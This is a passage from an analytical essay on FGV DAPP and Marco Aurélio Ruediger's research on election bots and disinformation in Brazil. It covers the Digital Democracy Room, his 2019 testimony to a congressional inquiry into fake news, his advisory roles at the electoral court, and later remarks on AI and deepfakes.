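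*Bots, Elections, and Controversies* (Pacheco, 2023) analysed 437 million tweets from 13 million accounts associated with Brazilian politics between 2018 and 2023. It found that bot engagement rose almost continuously, with a surge during the COVID-19 pandemic. This supports DAPP's general concern, but a trend over several years cannot confirm DAPP's percentage for a single debate.

Twitter objected to outside studies of this kind in a reply to Trending Botics that did not mention DAPP. It argued that outsiders see only an account's public signals, while the company has much more information, and that public data do not reflect its measures against bots in real time. The first point applies to DAPP, which also used public data. But limited information can lead researchers to miss bots as well as flag real people, so it doesn't show that the published figures were too high. Twitter also had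 a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and its statement did not include its own count of bots.

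## Advice to public bodies and the school of communication

FGV DAPP could use public data to show that accounts were automated, but not who had paid for them. Its 2018 policy paper on the 2014 election ends with proposals for the state. FGV DAPP considered the matter urgent because the 2018 campaigns would receive public funds and could spend them on boosting (paying a social network to show a post to more people), and it feared that some of the money would go to bots. The paper exaggerates how much the rules had changed when it says that Brazil had none on internet campaigning in 2014, since it also reports that the TSE fined Rousseff's coalition for an illegal website in that election.

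### Recommendations on bots

DAPP wanted campaigns to account continuously, to the TSE and to civil society, for the public money they spent online. Its work on 2014 shows the need for this, since the campaigns' accounts listed the contractors and the amounts paid but not the work done. Fuller accounts would help in tracking official spending, though they would not reveal a supporter who bought bots privately.

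DAPP also proposed a platform where people could register bots and report suspicious ones. A register would help separate news feeds and customer service accounts from bots that pose as voters, but only honest operators have a reason to sign up. Public reports could identify some of the other bots, but could also produce many false alarms, because people in a heated campaign easily mistake their opponents for bots. The paper does not say who would run the platform or what would happen to an unregistered account.

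The remaining proposal was to train public officials to detect bots and foreign interference early enough to act. This is the most practical of the proposals because it requires little or no new law. But even well-trained officials would need the platforms' records to find out who was behind an account.

In January 2019, three months after the election, Ruediger, Liguori Filho and colleagues addressed electoral law in *Bots and Brazil´s electoral legal system*. They argue that people choose candidates for their plans and record, or for personal qualities such as honesty, and that false information distorts both kinds of judgement. In their view, fake news is new in how it spreads, because bots that pose as people can share a story enough to carry it into the mainstream.

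If the harm comes from how a story spreads, a law could target concealed automation without requiring judges to decide whether each post was true. But the case for such a law depends on how often bots carry stories into the mainstream. Ruediger's analysis of the first 2018 debate for DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research lab, found few bots and little effect from false statements.

### The Digital Democracy Room

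That analysis came from DAPP's main project of the 2018 campaign, the Digital Democracy Room (Sala de Democracia Digital), also known as #observa2018. DAPP launched it on 25 July 2018 and ran it from its main office in Rio de Janeiro. Its researchers published daily analyses of social media discussion of the candidates and public policy, and of attempts to manipulate the debate. FGV's *2018 elections* describes the editorial line as "technical, impartial and nonpartisan".

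The Room's partners abroad were the Atlantic Council and the National Democratic Institute (NDI), both based in Washington; the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network; a data visualisation centre at New York University; and the Digital Ethics Lab of the Oxford Internet Institute. In Brazil, DAPP worked with the Instituto de Tecnologia e Equidade, the company Rustcon, FGV's law school in São Paulo and FGV Projetos. The media partners were the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, CBN radio, the news site Nexo, Elo Company and the fact-checking agency Lupa.

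The media partners gave DAPP a way to reach voters during the campaign. But daily publication gives researchers less time to find their mistakes, and a candidate can use a figure about the other side's bots as campaign material before anyone has checked it.

According to his ESMPU biography, Ruediger directed the Room in 2019, but it was already running in 2018. DAPP later extended the project beyond Brazil. *Digital Democracy Room* (2022), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide directory, lists three Latin American partners: the Argentine fact-checker Chequeado, Colombia's Linterna Verde, and the Peruvian investigative outlet Ojo Público.

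### Testimony to Congress

On 27 November 2019 Ruediger testified before a joint congressional inquiry into fake news, at a hearing two PT deputies had requested. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), records that he spoke for himself and not for FGV.

He told the inquiry that disinformation was broader than fake news, since a campaign can also use true statements to destroy trust in institutions. In his account, anonymous authors produce the material, bots spread it and influencers amplify it, often across several platforms. He illustrated this with a single case, in which a message from one Twitter bot reached 1,521 users, most of them people and 250 of them bots.

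Ruediger also said that foreign interference existed but was too small to change a result, and that most of the interference came from Brazilians. This was a clear change of emphasis from the previous year's policy paper, which gave 17 of its 60 pages to signs of a Russian connection. He gave the inquiry no measurements to support the new judgement, but it fits the evidence better than the earlier argument based on profile pictures.

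His proposals went further than those of 2018. He suggested using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to trace public money to the messages it paid for. A blockchain can stop a contractor from changing an entry later but cannot ensure that the entry was true. He also wanted the government to appoint the data protection authority that the law already provided for, and to widen the law.

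A senator asked Ruediger to explain his proposal for testing algorithms. He answered that outsiders can't see the code that ranks search results or posts, but several research centres could put the same queries to a platform and compare the results. He recalled that an innocent Google search about black women teaching had returned racist material. He thought such a test could help a platform decide where to look during an election, though it would not prove bad faith. The proposal is sensible because it needs no access to trade secrets and other researchers can repeat the test.

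Ruediger called making the platforms accountable "absolutely central". Someone defamed by a newspaper knows who the editor is and can sue, whereas an anonymous video does its damage before the courts can act. He was especially worried about YouTube channels whose owners and funders were unknown, and thought Brazil should adapt some of its media rules to them.

The other witness, the engineer Miguel de Andrade Freitas of the Catholic University in Rio, disagreed in part. He thought it very difficult to hold a service responsible for what its users send, particularly WhatsApp, which people use for private messages. He preferred to enforce companies' existing duty under the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, to give courts certain records. He had found that when people forward a picture or video on WhatsApp, the copies usually keep the address of the first uploaded file, so a court could ask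 WhatsApp which user had uploaded it without reading anyone's messages. The method does not work for plain text, and the person who uploaded a file may not have made it.

The two men were partly discussing different services. WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages, so making it liable for their content would pressure it to weaken the encryption. YouTube hosts public videos and can examine them, which makes Ruediger's case much stronger there. Freitas himself thought a WhatsApp group with a public invitation link should count as public.

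Senator Humberto Costa asked whether regulating fake news could reduce freedom of expression. Ruediger replied that people must be free to give their opinions, but not to the point of destroying the conditions that make this freedom possible. He cited the philosophers Karl Popper and John Rawls on tolerating the intolerant. But Rawls set a demanding standard in *A Theory of Justice*, where he allows a society to restrict an intolerant group only when the society has good reason to believe that its own security and free institutions are in danger. A false story about a candidate would rarely meet that standard, while an organised attempt to overturn an election might. Ruediger acknowledged that it would be necessary to decide who regulates and within what limits, but he did not propose an answer.

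Deputy Paulo Ramos objected that the inquiry existed to identify people who had already broken the law, not to hold an academic debate about improving the system. In his closing answer, Ruediger said the 2020 municipal elections would be much worse, with more than 5,000 contests to watch. He offered to send the inquiry his methodology and to help with data.

### Advising the electoral court

Ruediger, who had advised the TSE, told Congress that it and the regional electoral courts ran the voting well but had a "very serious" lack of capacity to deal with online campaigns. He said the procedures for investigating and punishing abuses were too slow for elections that now happened in real time.

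Gilmar Mendes, then president of the TSE, signed an order on 8 December 2017 creating the court's Advisory Council on the Internet and Elections (TSE, 2017). The council could study the internet's influence on elections, in particular fake news and bots, give opinions on questions from the court's president, and propose improvements to the rules. It could not make rules or investigate anyone, and its members were unpaid. Seven of the ten members came from the court, the army, the intelligence agency and federal ministries. The other three were Ruediger, Thiago Tavares of the online safety organisation SaferNet, and a member of CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee.

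That last appointment caused a dispute within a week. The minutes of a CGI.br committee meeting, *Ata Reuniao 15 12 2017* (2017), record that Flávia Lefèvre questioned announcements that the committee was part of the court's new group. When one member of an institution joins an advisory body, it can look as if the whole institution supports the body's work.

The TSE (2021) set up two further bodies in September, a year before the next general election. The Election Transparency Commission could examine the court's transparency plan, follow the development and auditing of the voting systems, and recommend changes. Ruediger joined the other body, the Election Transparency Observatory, which was to help the commission and the court and improve public knowledge of how Brazilians vote. The founding order gave the Observatory no auditing powers. FGV DAPP's first activity there was an event on 4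 October 2021, according to FGV Comunicação. The TSE's *Relação dos integrantes do Observatório da Transparência das Eleições* (2022), a membership list dated 9 May, shows Ruediger as the department's full member and his colleague Amaro Grassi as his substitute.

These documents show that the court wanted his advice, but not that it followed any. By his own account, the court still lacked the necessary capacity two years after the council began. The TSE (2021) created a permanent programme against disinformation in August of that year, in line with what he had asked for. But many others were asking for something similar, and the court had its own reasons to act, so this is weak evidence of his influence.

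The court's speed may also have been less of a problem than he suggested. According to Courthouse News, the election lawyer Fernando Neisser said that the electoral courts can remove content in an hour or two that might take ordinary courts a month. He attributed this partly to agreements the court has had with social media companies since 2018. Even so, an hour can be too long for a viral post.

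Giving the court more capacity also does not settle how much power it should have. In *Current Challenges in Digital Elections*, Kira describes the court's newer rules on AI-generated content and platforms' duties as an attempt by judges to fill gaps in legislation. The paper raises questions about the rules' legitimacy and enforcement, and about the court's legal competence. Ruediger makes a strong case for a better-equipped court, but this is not by itself an argument for letting judges write rules that Congress has not passed.

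In August the TSE (2026) turned the 2017 council into an Advisory Council on Information Integrity and the 2026 Elections. The council remains purely advisory, but its remit now includes the misuse of artificial intelligence. It was to meet about once a month until 31 December 2026, unless the court's president extended its term. The order lists ten fields for its members, including technology, the press and academia, but leaves the appointments for later. Ruediger's undated profile at FGV Comunicação still lists him as a member of the Internet and Elections council, but this does not establish that he sits on its successor.

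His other memberships are mostly international. His ESMPU biography lists the Latin American advisory committee of Social Science One, a research initiative created with Facebook to study the effects of social networks on elections. His FGV Comunicação biography lists a guild of researchers on influence operations at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Both include the NDI's Design for Democracy Coalition. Only this membership can be dated, because Ruediger told Congress that he had represented the coalition at a conference in 2019. At the same hearing he complained that Facebook had become steadily more closed to researchers.

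### FGV Comunicação and artificial intelligence

The TSE's May 2022 list still used DAPP's name, so the department probably became the School of Communication, Media and Information (FGV Comunicação) after that month. Ruediger's profile lists him as the school's dean, but it is undated and cannot confirm that he still held the post in late 2026. It gives his research fields as communication, democracy, and public management and transparency, with a focus on technology. These are largely DAPP's old subjects.

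The school's main addition to DAPP's work is teaching. It offers a professional master's degree and MBA programmes with Aberje, the Brazilian association for corporate communication, and Ruediger sits on Aberje's advisory council. This brings the school closer to companies, while DAPP had worked mainly on government and public debate.

Ruediger spoke about artificial intelligence at an Aberje event that the school hosted in Rio, on a panel with communication managers from two energy companies. According to an undated account by FGV Comunicação, he argued that people need a broad cultural repertoire to think critically when they use AI and to know when to trust its output. He also said that they would stay relevant only by broadening that repertoire, because AI both helps and competes with them.

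He had already raised the subject with Congress in 2019, when asked about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people. At a conference in Copenhagen that year, he had watched what seemed to be a live video address by Donald Trump, until the organisers revealed that they had made it with AI. He concluded that nobody could recognise a good deepfake by eye and that Brazil needed stronger institutions and better data protection. A broad education would not have exposed the video, but it can help people notice implausible claims and look for another source. His advice at the Aberje event is therefore more useful for checking what a chatbot writes than for judging whether a recording is real.
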